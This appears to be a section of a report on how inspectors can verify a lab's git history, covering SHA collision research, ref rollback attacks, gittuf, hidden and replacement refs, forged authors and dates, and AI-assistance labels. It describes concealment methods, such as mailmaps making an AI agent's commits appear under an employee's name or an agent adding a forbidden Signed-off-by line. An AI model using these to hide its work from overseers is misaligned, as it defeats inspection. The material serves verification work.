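The best collision attack on SHA-256 had remained at 31 steps since 2013. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search*, extended it to 37, using an automated search for patterns of difference that people had previously built by hand. Their attack is theoretical. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2*, achieved practical collisions for 35 steps. They also tried 38, but the probability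 of success was too low for an effective attack.

*Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) raised the record for attacks that match a given SHA-256 hash from 45 steps to 47. Such an attack counts as a success if it needs fewer than 2<sup>256</sup> attempts, which can still be far more than any computer could make.

The remaining 27 steps are a larger margin than they may seem, because each added step can greatly increase the work an attack requires. In the years before SHAttered, finding a collision took 2<sup>35</sup> operations for SHA-1 cut to 64 steps and 2<sup>57.7</sup> for 75 steps, nearly seven million times as many. SHA-1 and SHA-256 differ too much for these figures to predict when SHA-256 might be broken.

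Cryptographers also had plenty of warning about SHA-1, because a theoretical attack on all 80 steps was published in 2005, twelve years before anyone produced a collision. There is no comparable attack on the full SHA-256, and the December 2026 warnings about public-key cryptography concern signatures, not hash functions. An inspector can rely on SHA-256 today, although the jump from 31 to 37 steps in one year is a reason to keep following the research.

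### Git 3.0 and the change of default

Git has been able to create SHA-256 repositories since 2020, but few developers use them because other software has been slow to support them. Git 3.0 will make SHA-256 the default for new repositories because the existing protections for SHA-1 cover known attacks, but the developers expect researchers to find more, according to Git's list of planned breaking changes.

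At a meeting in September 2026, the developers scheduled version 3.0 for spring 2027. GitLab reports that by then its forge had supported SHA-256 for about a year, and GitHub had announced a private beta, with general availability to follow in a few months. Development was still on schedule in early December, when Nesbitt listed a first preview of version 2.98. That is the last release planned before 2.99 and 3.0, which will come out together. That week's GitHub news did not include general availability for SHA-256.

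The new default won't affect existing repositories, and git's developers have no plan to drop SHA-1. A lab's main repository will probably be years old, so it will stay on SHA-1 unless the lab converts it. Conversion is awkward while other copies still use SHA-1. *Git considers SHA-256, Rust, LLMs, and more* (Corbet, 2025) reported that the code for exchanging commits between SHA-1 and SHA-256 repositories needed an estimated 200 to 400 patches, of which about 100 were done.

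An inspector can recognise a SHA-256 repository by its 64-digit IDs.

### Converting a repository between inspections

Converting a repository from SHA-1 to SHA-256 changes every object ID. If an inspector records the head hash in March and the lab converts its repository in April, that hash won't match anything there in June.

The lab would have a legitimate reason to convert its repository from SHA-1 to SHA-256, and git's developers recommend the stronger function. But the lab could also change names and dates during the conversion, and the new repository would look consistent. The inspector can rule this out in two ways.

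The simpler way is to require the lab to keep the old repository. The inspector finds the recorded commit there, recomputes the hashes, converts a copy on a separate machine and compares the result with the lab's version. A conversion that changes only the IDs involves no random choices, so both conversions should produce the same head hash if they follow the same rules.

If the old repository is gone, the inspector needs a table that matches each old ID with its new one. The inspector can't rely on the lab's assurance that the table is correct, but can check it by rebuilding the old objects from the new ones. Blobs contain no object IDs, so the inspector hashes them with SHA-1 and compares the results with the table. For trees and commits, the inspector replaces the new IDs inside them with the old ones before hashing. If the rebuilt head commit has the hash that the inspector recorded in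 March, the lab has converted the same history.

This check is only as strong as SHA-1. If the lab had prepared two versions of a file with the same SHA-1 hash before March, either one would produce the same old head hash, and the lab could choose which to convert. Once the inspector has recorded the new SHA-256 head hash, the lab can no longer switch versions.

Even if the lab hasn't converted to SHA-256, an inspector can make a full clone on the first visit with an independent build of git, compute a SHA-256 hash of every object in it, and record a single SHA-256 hash of the resulting list. The clone can then stay at the lab. Unlike copying down a head hash, this requires access to all the files during the visit, but it prevents the lab from later replacing any of them with a version it had prepared.

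## Checking that the copy is complete and displayed as stored

A valid hash chain shows that the inspector has all the ancestors of a particular commit, but not that the lab handed over every branch or that each branch ends where it did last week. Branches are recorded in refs, which are outside the chain. Even when the copy is complete, some git features can make it display names, dates and parents that differ from those in the stored objects.

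### Refs as a gap in the chain

A commit doesn't refer to later commits. Suppose a branch has five commits, A to E, and the lab changes its ref from E to C. A new clone will then have only A, B and C. Every hash in the clone will be correct, `git fsck` will find no errors, and nothing will indicate that D and E ever existed. Deleting the ref hides the whole branch. Neither change alters any object, so the lab could delete a ref on the morning of an inspection and restore it in the evening.

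*On omitting commits and committing omissions* (Torres-Arias, Ammula and colleagues, 2016) describes a family of attacks that work this way, in which the attacker can change files on the server but doesn't have the developers' signing keys. The attacker needs only a text editor to change a ref. Signing doesn't help, because a signature covers a commit and not the ref that points to it. Torres had already warned git's developers in 2015, in *[RFC] Malicously tampering git metadata?*, that the attacks work even if everyone signs every commit.

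In one attack, which the researchers call a branch teleport, an honest developer does most of the work:

1. The main branch ends at C1, a tested commit. A separate branch ends at C2, which contains experimental code.
2. The attacker replaces C1's ID in the main branch's ref with C2's.
3. A developer who has built a new commit, C3, on top of C1 tries to push it. Git refuses, because the main branch has changed, and tells the developer to fetch the changes first.
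4. The developer fetches C2, merges it with C3 and pushes the result.

The experimental code is now in the main branch, and a real developer made the merge that put it there. The other attacks are simpler:

| Attack | Change on the server | What developers believe |
|---|---|---|
| Tag teleport | The tag for release 1.1 points to release 1.0 | They have release 1.1, and its signature is valid |
| Branch rollback | A branch of security patches points to an earlier patch | The later patches don't exist |
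| Global rollback | The main branch points to a commit before the newest ones | The project ends there |
| Effort duplication | The server withholds a new commit for a while | Nobody has done that work, so they do it again |
| Deletion | A branch or tag is missing | There is no such branch or release |

The signature check succeeds in the tag attack because release 1.0 has a valid signature of its own. Torres-Arias and colleagues confirmed that the attacks worked on a standard git server and on GitHub, GitLab and other popular hosts.

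A lab with banned work to hide would use rollback or deletion. It would have no use for effort duplication, but that attack depends on giving two people different histories at the same time, which the lab would want to be able to do. Developers often have copies of only the branches they work on, so they may not notice.

### A signed log of ref changes

Torres-Arias and colleagues proposed that developers sign a log of every push and that the server only store it. Putting the branch's name inside each commit would not be enough, because after a rollback the older commit would still have the right name in it. The log works as follows:

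1. A developer who pushes adds an entry containing the branch's name, its new head hash and the hash of the previous entry, and signs it.
2. A developer who fetches checks that the branch matches its latest entry, then adds a random number to a list stored with the log.
3. The next person to push copies the numbers on that list into the new entry.
4. At each push or fetch, the developer's software checks that the log has only grown and that the developer's own last number is still there.

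If the server rolls the main branch back, the branch no longer matches the log, and the server can't sign a false log entry to hide the change. If the server shows one developer an out-of-date log, the entries it held back won't contain that developer's number.

The researchers wrote an 86-line prototype and tested it with the five most popular repositories on GitHub. The log increased a repository's size by between 0.009% and 6.5%. They conclude that the increase is less than 1%, which is true of four of the five. Pushes took 1.6 to 2.0 seconds longer and fetches 1.7 to 2.1 seconds longer, mainly because the prototype had to contact the server several times. Git's developers accepted some of the researchers' patches, but git still has no such log.

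Two of the researchers later helped to build gittuf. *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security* (Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues, 2025) describes how it combines a similar log with signed rules about whose keys may change which branches, tags or files. For example, a rule can require two of three named people to approve any change to the main branch. Anyone with a copy of the repository, the log and the rules can check whether developers followed the rules, without relying on the forge's records. Reza Curtmola, one of gittuf's designers, told the New Jersey Institute of Technology that users can't independently verify a git server's activity log.

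In tests on the repositories of git and Kubernetes (a system for running software on clusters), gittuf increased storage use by 0.7% to 3.6%. Checking a push took at most 0.59 seconds on average.

Few projects use gittuf so far. At the time of the paper, only some projects of two Linux Foundation bodies, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, and a pilot at Bloomberg used it. OpenSSF's *From Sandbox to Incubating* (2025) announced that gittuf had moved up from the foundation's entry-level stage and had recently reached beta. The Linux distribution Debian (2026) was testing a package of version 0.14.1 in June.

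Full protection requires every contributor to use gittuf and sign their pushes, and most developers don't even sign their commits. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found verified signatures on only 10% of commits in 60 open-source repositories. According to gittuf's design document, last revised in May 2025, the software did not yet check new log entries automatically when a developer fetched them.

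### The log when the lab holds the keys

Each entry in gittuf's log is an ordinary git commit with no files. The design document prints a real one, with this message:

```
RSL Reference Entry

ref: refs/heads/main
targetID: 6cb8e5c546eab3d0e1d245014de8003febb8e9b3
number: 5
```

Its author and committer lines give the date as 08:47:43 on 21 October 2024 (UTC−4). Whoever makes an entry can choose that date, as with any other commit.

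Yelgundhalli and colleagues explain that a forge could keep two conflicting logs undetected only if it also had the developers' signing keys. We assume the lab has those keys, so it can write an entire new log, sign each entry with the right employee's key, and give that log to the inspector. This takes little more computation than rewriting the commits.

Gittuf's designers also exclude from their threat model attacks in which the forge keeps serving an old version of everything, because developers talk by email and chat and would soon notice. An inspector isn't part of those conversations, so can't rely on them to reveal an old copy.

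The log is still useful against an administrator who has only one key. It also makes any hash that an inspector recorded earlier more useful, because the hash of the newest log entry covers every position the log lists for every branch, while a head hash covers only one branch. If the inspector recorded the log entry's hash in March, the lab can't remove a deleted branch from the log in June without the inspector noticing.

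However, git's cleanup may have deleted the branch's commits, because the log contains their IDs only as text, which doesn't protect them. The inspector would then have the ID of a commit that the lab can't produce. If the lab never logged a branch, or kept the work in another repository, the log doesn't help.

### What a clone leaves out

Even an honest server doesn't send everything in its repository. A plain `git clone` copies the branches and tags and the objects they lead to. It skips all other refs, including those where gittuf stores its log and rules.

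| Missing from the copy | How to find it | How the lab could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Refs other than branches and tags | `git clone --mirror` | Create, move or delete refs |
| Hidden refs | `git for-each-ref` on the server's disk | Edit the server's settings or the refs |
| Unreachable objects | `git cat-file --batch-all-objects --batch-check` on the disk | Run git's cleanup |
| Reflogs | `git reflog`, or the `logs` directory on the disk | Add, delete or expire entries |
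| Older commits, in a shallow clone | `git fetch --unshallow` | Edit the file named `shallow` |
| File contents, in a partial clone | `git rev-list --objects --all --missing=print` lists the gaps | Choose what to leave out when making the copy |

Hidden refs are the hardest of these to detect from outside. According to git's manual, the setting `transfer.hideRefs` makes a server omit chosen refs from the list it sends at the start of a fetch or push. Even a mirror clone therefore omits them, and the person cloning can't turn the setting off. The manual warns that outsiders may still be able to get the hidden objects, but an inspector doesn't know which objects to ask for. The manual also recommends keeping private data in a separate repository, which would hide a lab's work better.

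Unreachable objects are those that no ref leads to, such as D and E after the rollback. An inspector with access to the server's disk can read them like any other object until git's cleanup removes them.

A shallow clone contains only recent commits. According to the `git clone` manual, `--depth` sets how many to copy, and `--reject-shallow` makes git refuse to clone from a shallow source. In a shallow repository, git treats the commits listed in the `shallow` file as having no parents, so the history seems to begin there. The stored commits still have their parent lines, so an apparent first commit with a parent line is a sign of missing history.

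A partial clone has all the commits but not all the files. The manual explains that with the option `--filter=blob:none`, git leaves out file contents until it needs them. An inspector who disconnects such a copy from the lab's server can read every message and date but may have little of the code. Cloning again without the filter solves this.

Reflogs could reveal a rollback directly. Kees Cook's reflog helped explain the rewritten kernel commits, but it was on Cook's own computer, and reflogs record only updates in the local repository. Bare repositories, which forges use, don't keep reflogs unless an administrator turns them on. By default, Git's cleanup also removes entries after 90 days, or after 30 if the branch no longer leads to the commit, which is the case for the entries that would show a rollback.

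The lab can also falsify a reflog with git's own commands. `git reflog delete` removes one entry, and `git reflog drop` removes the whole log for a ref. According to the manual, `git reflog write` adds an entry with any message, as long as both object IDs in the entry exist. A reflog that shows no rollback is therefore weak evidence that none happened, but if it does show one, the inspector learns the ID of a commit to ask for.

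### Replacement refs and the mailmap

Two features change what git displays without altering the original commit. One is the replacement ref, which makes git use one object's contents in place of another's. Developers use it to correct a commit or attach an older history without changing any IDs.

A lab could run `git replace --edit 2be7fcb4` on Dave Watson's documentation fix, change the date in the editor that opens, and save. `git log` would then show the false date next to the real object ID. Most other commands would do the same, including `git cat-file`, which people use to read raw objects. Git's manual lists the exceptions, including `git fsck`, which would check the original commit and find nothing wrong.

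An option placed straight after `git` turns replacements off:

```
git cat-file commit 2be7fcb4                        (replacement)
git --no-replace-objects cat-file commit 2be7fcb4   (original)
```

Setting the environment variable `GIT_NO_REPLACE_OBJECTS` has the same effect on every command, and `git replace -l` lists the replacements. Anyone who can write to the repository can add or delete them. A mirror clone copies replacement refs and a plain clone doesn't, so the option matters more when inspecting a mirror clone. An older feature, the file `info/grafts`, changes which parents git shows for a commit. It doesn't affect `git cat-file`, which still prints the original parent lines.

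The mailmap is a text file named `.mailmap` that replaces names and email addresses in git's output. It is meant for people who have committed under several names or addresses. But this line would make an AI agent's commits appear under an employee's name:

```
Jane Doe <jane@example.com> <agent@example.com>
```

Git also reads mailmaps from the locations set in `mailmap.file` and `mailmap.blob`, so one may be in use even if the project has no `.mailmap` file. Anyone with write access can edit a mailmap file. If the file is part of the project, the commit history shows the edits, but a file elsewhere on the disk may have no history.

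The option `--no-mailmap` makes `git log` show the stored names. *Using .mailmap*, a wiki page on GitHub, explains that in custom log formats the codes `%aN` and `%aE` give the name and address after mapping. The codes `%an` and `%ae` give them as stored. `git cat-file` ignores the mailmap unless the user asks for it.

### A procedure for the inspector

An inspector can avoid most of these problems by starting from the lab's disks instead of a clone:

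1. Copy the whole disk of the server that runs the forge, along with its backups and any storage that its repositories share. The copy can stay at the lab.
2. Examine it with a separate, up-to-date build of git on an independent machine. Create an empty repository there in the same format, and copy in only the objects, refs and reflogs.
3. List every ref with `git for-each-ref` and every object with `git cat-file --batch-all-objects --batch-check`. Look closely at commits that no branch or tag leads to.
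4. Read the commits with `git --no-replace-objects cat-file commit`, followed by the object ID.
5. Do the same with copies from developers' laptops, build servers and other machines, and compare the results.

The new repository in step 2 doesn't include the lab's settings, including any that hide refs or change names. It is also safer, because settings and scripts inside a repository can make git run other programs. Cloning over the network has risks too. Help Net Security reports that version 2.56.1 fixed a flaw that let a malicious server make git write outside the refs directory.

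### Comparing copies from several machines

A developer's laptop records where the server's branches were at the last fetch, in refs such as `refs/remotes/origin/main`. If the lab has since moved the main branch from E back to C, the laptop's ref still points to E. The inspector can use the commit ID in that ref like a hash recorded on an earlier visit. If that commit isn't in the server's branch, someone has moved the branch back or rewritten it since the laptop last fetched.

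A comparison like this exposed an attempt to put a backdoor in the Linux kernel in 2003, before the project used git. Yelgundhalli and colleagues recount that the attacker, who controlled only a mirror of the repository, added malicious code to it, and a contributor noticed that the primary copy didn't have that code.

A lab that administers all its machines can install the same altered history on each. Ten laptops that match the server are then hardly better evidence than one, because they would match whether the lab was honest or had forged the history thoroughly. A match is stronger evidence if the inspector chooses the machines without notice and copies their disks before anyone can update them.

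Copies can also differ because developers routinely tidy their commits before a merge, so a difference is more suspicious on a main branch. Either way, the inspector can compare the two versions and ask the lab to explain a particular commit. To prevent this, the lab would have to find and alter every copy, including any on the laptops of employees who are away.

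## Checking who wrote a commit

Git doesn't check the names recorded in commits, so an inspector can't be sure they are real, even with a complete copy of the repository that can be read as stored. A forge checks which account pushes a commit, but GitHub displays the account that matches the commit's email address, which may belong to someone other than the person who pushed it.

### Where git gets a name

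Git normally reads the name and address from two settings, which a developer fills in once on a new computer:

```
git config --global user.name "Jane Doe"
git config --global user.email jane@example.com
```

There are several ways to use a different identity. Each of these has an equivalent for the email address:

| Method | Lines it changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| `git config user.name "Jane Doe"` | Author and committer | All later commits in that copy of the repository |
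| `git -c user.name="Jane Doe" commit` | Author and committer | One commit |
| Environment variable `GIT_AUTHOR_NAME` | Author | Until the user clears it |
| Environment variable `GIT_COMMITTER_NAME` | Committer | Until the user clears it |
| `git commit --author="Jane Doe <jane@example.com>"` | Author | One commit |

The environment variables override the settings, and `--author` overrides both. Git accepts anything except an empty name, though it strips characters such as angle brackets that would break the format of the line.

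A careless forger may leave traces. Someone who uses only `--author` to credit Jane Doe will still have their own name on the committer line. If nobody has set an email address, git may make one up from the username and the computer's name, such as `mchen@node14.example.com`, which connects the commit to a machine. But a forger who sets both names and both addresses leaves neither trace.

The author line can also be wrong when nobody is trying to deceive. An AI coding agent that runs `git commit` on a developer's laptop uses the developer's settings, so the commit names the developer even if the agent wrote all of it.

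### How GitHub matches an address to an account

A developer who pushes to GitHub has to log in and have permission to change the repository. GitHub can therefore identify who pushed each commit, but doesn't show this on the commit's page. To display the author, it looks for an account with the email address on the author line. If it finds one, it shows that account's name and picture, with a link to the profile.

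GitHub doesn't credit a commit to the person who pushed it, because people often push commits that others wrote. If it did, Junio Hamano would appear as the author of Dave Watson's documentation fix. GitHub accepts that users can impersonate each other, but considers the risk low. It recommends signing commits and handles impersonation as abuse when someone reports it.

The picture and profile make a false name look as if GitHub had confirmed it. GitHub's API can mislead in the same way. ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy* explains that the API returns two records of the author. The first is the name, email address and date from the commit. The second gives an account's username and ID number, and looks like an independent record of who was logged in. But GitHub produces it by looking up the email address in the first record, so if the address is false, both records are wrong.

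In *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult*, Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues tested this with a commit in the name of Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating a project's outdated components. One researcher pushed it from an ordinary account, and GitHub displayed it like a real Dependabot commit. GitHub also doesn't notify users when someone else pushes a commit with their email address.

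The account GitHub shows for a commit can change even though the commit doesn't. Users can add an email address to their account without proving they own it, as long as no other account has it. GitHub then credits them with every old commit that contains the address. GitHub also emails the address, but tells recipients to ignore the message if they didn't make the request. Holtgrave and colleagues call this contribution hijacking.

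Recomputing the hashes won't reveal a hijacking, because GitHub stores the link between an email address and an account outside the commit. An administrator of a lab's own forge could assign an AI agent's address to an employee's account, and years of the agent's commits would appear under the employee's name. The inspector should take the address from the stored commit and treat the account link as a separate claim by the lab.

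Some forges can be stricter. Gerrit, a code-review server, normally rejects a commit if the committer's address isn't registered to the account uploading it. An administrator can exempt users from this check by giving them the "Forge Committer Identity" permission. On a lab's server, the lab decides who gets it.

### How common mismatches are on GitHub

Holtgrave and colleagues also measured how many projects such attacks could affect, in work presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025. They chose 50,328 GitHub projects that at least five other software packages depend on, and collected about 25.9 million commits.

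To compare the names in commits with the accounts that pushed them, they needed GitHub's record of pushes. GitHub makes only 90 days and 300 events per project available, so they could do this for just 7,546 of the projects, between April and July 2024:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Commits in the recorded pushes | 437,211 |
| Commits with the same account as author, committer and pusher | 30.1% |
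| Projects where all commits had the same account in all three roles | 1,067 (14.1%) |
| Projects with at least one commit where the accounts differed | 6,479 (85.9%) |
| Projects where the accounts differed in every commit | 2,368 (31.4%) |

The 85.9% comes from these 7,546 projects, about 15% of the total, although the paper's abstract applies it to the whole sample. It also doesn't measure forgery, since the accounts differ whenever a maintainer pushes a contributor's work or a bot copies commits from another server. In the project for IntelliJ, a programming tool made by JetBrains, a bot is both the committer and the pusher of every commit the researchers collected. A forged commit wouldn't stand out in most of these projects, because mismatches are normal there.

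The study's best-known figure is probably too high. According to the abstract, an attacker could claim 573,043 email addresses and take credit for the commits that contain them. In the body of the paper, this number is all 578,897 addresses in the commits minus 5,854 with an invalid format, so it seems to include addresses that already belong to GitHub accounts, which nobody else can claim. Holtgrave and colleagues could link 71% of the 348,662 committers' addresses to an account, which leaves about 101,000 unclaimed. They don't give a separate figure for authors. They also found about three million commits with no linked account.

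If an email address belongs to a domain that nobody owns any more, an attacker can register the domain, receive its mail, prove to GitHub that the address is theirs and add a key for signing commits. The researchers found 4,107 such domains among 138,743. A lab already runs its own domain, so it can do this with the addresses of current and former staff without buying anything.

Holtgrave and colleagues reported the problem to GitHub in July 2024. In October GitHub confirmed that the demonstrations worked but said the behaviour was intended, though it might become stricter in future. The researchers want GitHub to show which account pushed each commit. They also reviewed 55 articles and guides on the subject. Thirty warned about commits in someone else's name, and none mentioned contribution hijacking.

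### The PHP commits of March 2021

On 28 March 2021, someone pushed two commits to git.php.net, the PHP project's own server, and both commits contained a backdoor. PHP is a programming language that runs many websites. PHP.Watch's *git.php.net server compromised, move to GitHub, and delayed updates* (2021) reports that the commits impersonated Rasmus Lerdorf, who founded the project, and Nikita Popov, one of its main developers. Both had the message "[skip-ci] Fix typo". The part in brackets tells a project's automatic tests not to run, and the rest was presumably meant to make the change look trivial.

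Popov spotted the first commit, which carried Lerdorf's name. He reverted it and removed Lerdorf's access, assuming that someone had broken into Lerdorf's account. The second commit then arrived in Popov's own name. Anyone with permission to push could have entered Lerdorf's name on the first commit, so the name alone was no reason to suspect his account.

Popov checked the log of gitolite, the software that controlled access to the server. It listed the pushes for all the neighbouring commits but not for these two, which suggested that an intruder had taken over the server itself. The project moved its main repository to GitHub. The developers later discovered that git.php.net also accepted pushes over the web with a password, which gitolite didn't handle or record. The web server's log showed that someone had logged in as `rasmus` for the first push and as `nikic`, Popov's username, for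 the second.

So the account records matched the forged names, although neither Lerdorf nor Popov had made the commits. But the log showed that the attacker had tried the usernames `nikita.ppv`, `nikitappv` and `nikita` before the second push, and Popov wouldn't have had to guess his own. The attacker may have obtained passwords from a leaked user database, but then it is odd that they didn't also have the usernames.

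A developer exposed the first forgery by reading new code. With the second, Popov also knew that the named author hadn't written it. Both kinds of evidence could exist inside a lab, but the inspector would only get them if an employee was willing to talk. The lab would also have server logs, but it could edit them to delete the failed logins or add a successful login for whichever employee it wanted to name.

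### A false author in the trivy-action attack

The compromise of trivy-action in 2026 involved a more careful imitation. Trivy-action runs the Trivy security scanner in GitHub's automated build system. One of the commits in the attack appeared to belong to a different project, actions/checkout, which builds use to fetch their source code. These were its details:

| Part of the commit | What it contained |
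|---|---|
| Author and committer | Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the web company Vercel |
| Date | 9 January 2026, 07:42 UTC, earlier than the real date |
| Message | "Fix tag handling: preserve annotations and explicit fetch-tags (#2356)" |
| Change | 16 lines added to one file and 3 removed |

The number at the end of the commit message looks like a reference to a pull request, where developers would have discussed the change. GitHub matched the email address to Rauch's real account and linked to it.

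The commit's page on GitHub also appeared under actions/checkout, although the project had never merged the commit. GitHub shares objects between a repository and its forks, which are copies that other users make under their own accounts, so an attacker can push a commit to a fork and open it at the original project's web address without permission to change the original.

This also reveals the forgery, because no branch or tag in actions/checkout leads to the commit, so an ordinary clone of the project doesn't contain it. The commit is also unsigned, but so are most real ones. Rauch and the project's maintainers could confirm that they weren't involved, and the attacker can't alter GitHub's push records.

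None of this would help much against a lab. On its own server, the lab could put the false commit on the main branch, and every clone would include it. It could also add a matching pull request to the forge's database. Only the lab's own employees could deny having made or approved the commit.

### Message lines that credit AI tools

Because a commit has no field for AI help, developers and coding tools record it in the message, usually on a line at the end:

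```
Speed up data loading

Co-authored-by: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>
```

Programmers already used "Co-authored-by" for human colleagues. Claude Code has added such a line by default, though users can turn it off. GitHub shows the co-author next to the main author and looks up both addresses the same way.

A commit's hash covers its message, including any line that credits an AI agent, so an inspector with an earlier head hash can tell if the lab has since removed such a line. But nobody checks that the line was true when it was committed. A developer can type one without having used AI, delete one before committing, or tell the agent not to add one.

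Even an accurate label gives little detail about what the AI did. The same line could appear on a commit where the AI corrected a comment and on one where it designed and wrote an entire program.

### The Linux kernel's disclosure rule

The Linux kernel's developers tried to make such labels standard and gave up within a year. Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, first credited an AI with "Co-developed-by", the kernel's usual line for a second human author. According to LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, David Hildenbrand replied that a new line such as "Assisted-by" would be more suitable. The rule that followed asked contributors to name the model and any special analysis tools they had used:

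```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

In July 2026 Christian Brauner proposed that labels disclosing AI help say "LLM", for large language model, instead of naming the model. He argued that the name gave software companies free advertising and reviewers almost no information. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, asked other developers whether they agreed, and said that at least one maintainer was deleting the labels before accepting patches. A commit without a label could therefore come from a contributor who had disclosed everything. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested listing what the AI had done, as in `LLM [design, codegen, tests]`.

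The label's main problem was that most people didn't use it. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* reports that the label was on 1,884 of the 18,533 non-merge commits made for Linux 7.3 up to the seventh test release, or about 10%. Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that around 90% of contributors used language models. A contributor who uses AI may not use it for every patch, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many AI-assisted commits had no label.

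Many contributors didn't know about the rule, while others left the line out deliberately, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*. Some of those who knew the rule feared a hostile reaction. Their fear may have been justified, because most open-source projects ban or heavily restrict AI contributions, according to Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026).

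The maintainers agreed to drop the label at a meeting in Prague on 8 October 2026. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who had earlier defended the label, supported its removal. Laurent Pinchart objected that a rule tells people what the project expects even if some cheat. Torvalds replied that the project should expect contributors to understand their code, whatever tools they use.

The current version of *AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, no longer asks for an "Assisted-by" line, but it still forbids AI agents to add "Signed-off-by". The person submitting the patch has to review any AI-generated code, add the "Signed-off-by" line themselves and take full responsibility. By convention, then, kernel commits record who is responsible for a change rather than who or what wrote it. Git doesn't enforce the ban either, so an agent could still add the line.

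Separate kernel guidance still asks contributors to disclose generated code. The maintainers suggested disclosing it in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, argues that when someone finds a serious defect, it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code caused it. A cover letter isn't normally part of the commits it introduces, so their hashes don't cover it. This matters less for the kernel because public archives keep the emails. A lab that moved its disclosures from commits to internal email or review pages could edit them later without changing any object ID.

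An inspector should therefore not rely on counting labels to estimate how much of a lab's code AI wrote. The count would probably be too low even in an honest lab, as it was for the kernel, and a dishonest lab could make it as high or low as it liked.

### Testing a name against other records

The inspector can test the name in a commit against other records. Suppose a commit to a lab's training code names Jane Doe as author and committer, with a date on a Tuesday afternoon. The inspector could ask:

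- Which account pushed the commit, and from which machine? The forge and the company's login system may have separate logs.
- Was Doe at work? The lab may have records of holidays, building access and meetings.
- Did Doe work on the change beforehand? A large change usually leaves drafts, failed tests, messages to colleagues and replies to reviewers.
- Did an AI agent write the code? If the lab keeps logs of its models' output, the inspector can search them for distinctive lines from the commit.
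- Can Doe explain the change? In a private interview, the inspector could ask why the code works as it does and which alternatives failed.

The PHP case shows why the first question isn't enough. A matching account shows whose password or key someone used, but not who used it. A mismatch doesn't prove forgery either, because a colleague or a bot may have pushed the commit. The interview is better at identifying people who had no part in the work than at showing who typed the code, since someone who directed an AI agent closely might explain the code as well as someone who typed it.

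The lab controls all these records except what Doe tells the inspector. It could prepare a consistent set of logs for one commit and coach one employee. To do the same for thousands of commits, it would have to make the records in several systems match for each one and rely on every employee it named to support the story. The inspector can make this harder by choosing the commits without notice and interviewing the named people before the lab can brief them.

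## Checking when a commit was made

A commit's dates are as easy to falsify as its names. Git takes them from the clock on the committer's computer, unless the committer enters other dates. An inspector can look for contradictions, such as a commit dated before its parent. But honest mistakes also cause contradictions, and a careful forger can avoid them.

### Where git gets the two dates

Each of a commit's two dates is a count of seconds since 1970 and an offset from UTC, as in Dave Watson's documentation fix. The count alone determines the moment. The offset changes only the local time that git displays, so at most it hints at where the computer was. Offsets are easy to get wrong. An older version of Git's documentation page *Date Formats* gives Central European Time as two hours ahead of UTC instead of one.

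A user can set both dates for a single commit with environment variables:

```
GIT_AUTHOR_DATE="1768514400 -0800" \
GIT_COMMITTER_DATE="1768514400 -0800" \
git commit -m "Speed up data loading"
```

The resulting commit is dated 15 January 2026, 14:00 California time, no matter when someone runs the command. Git also accepts ordinary formats such as `2026-01-15T14:00:00`. `git commit --date` changes only the author date, so a forger who uses only this option leaves the real time on the committer line.

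In 2018 a user named Terry Lin made a set of backdated commits that spelled "LOVE" on Lin's GitHub page, and the next day asked git's developers whether being able to do this was a bug. Nieder (2018), in *I can do past and feature commits. It is a bug?*, replied that git intentionally lets users choose dates. For proof of when someone pushed a commit, Nieder suggested git's signed pushes, but added that the time would come from the server, so users would still have to trust the server, which in this case the lab runs.

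The inspector can list the stored numbers with one command, which prints each commit's ID, its parents' IDs, its author date and its committer date:

```
git --no-replace-objects log --all --date=raw --format='%H %P %ad %cd'
```

### Innocent causes of wrong dates

If a computer's clock is wrong, so are the dates of commits made on it. A wrong time zone can have the same effect. For example, if a developer in California sets the clock to the correct local time in winter but leaves the time zone as UTC, Git records times that are eight hours too early.

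Imports from older systems cause larger errors. Many projects used Subversion before git, and the program git-svn copies their history across. Some of the copied commits have a timestamp of zero, which is midnight on 1 January 1970. One project that moved to GitHub from Microsoft's CodePlex has eight commits dated half past midnight on 2 January 1970.

Several git commands also copy or replace dates as part of their normal work:

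| Command | Author date | Committer date |
|---|---|---|
| `git commit --amend` | Unchanged | Current time |
| `git commit --reuse-message` | Copied from another commit | Current time |
| `git rebase` | Unchanged | Current time |
| `git rebase --reset-author-date` | Current time | Current time |
| `git rebase --committer-date-is-author-date` | Unchanged | Copied from the author date |

*Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2022) examines how quickly other cryptocurrencies adopted security fixes from Bitcoin's code. Rebasing made this difficult to measure. Suppose a Bitcoin developer writes a fix in January and another project adds it by rebasing in March. The project's rebased commits keep their original author dates but get a committer date in March. If the project rebases again in October, the committer date changes to October,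 and nothing in the current history shows when the project got the fix. Andreina and colleagues had to recover earlier versions of the projects' histories from GitHub and a public archive of GitHub's activity.

The last option in the table can make a new commit look old on both lines. A developer asked for it in 2009 because importing the same emailed patches twice gave them different committer dates, and therefore different commit IDs. Git's manual now warns against it. In *doc*, the change that added the warning, Haugsbakk explains that the option can break git's assumption that committer dates never go backwards along a branch. Haugsbakk also writes that nobody has yet found a use for it in rebasing, but a lab could use it to hide when it rebased commits.

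### How often honest repositories fail

Flint, Chauhan and Dyer (2021), in *Escaping the Time Pit*, searched 23.2 million commits from 282,781 GitHub projects for impossible dates. The following year they extended the study to about 55 million commits in four collections, three from GitHub and one from SourceForge, an older host whose projects in the study used Subversion. They looked for three kinds of error:

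- a date before 19 November 1990, when the first full version of CVS, an older version-control system, came out
- a date later than the release of the collection itself
- a committer date earlier than that of a parent

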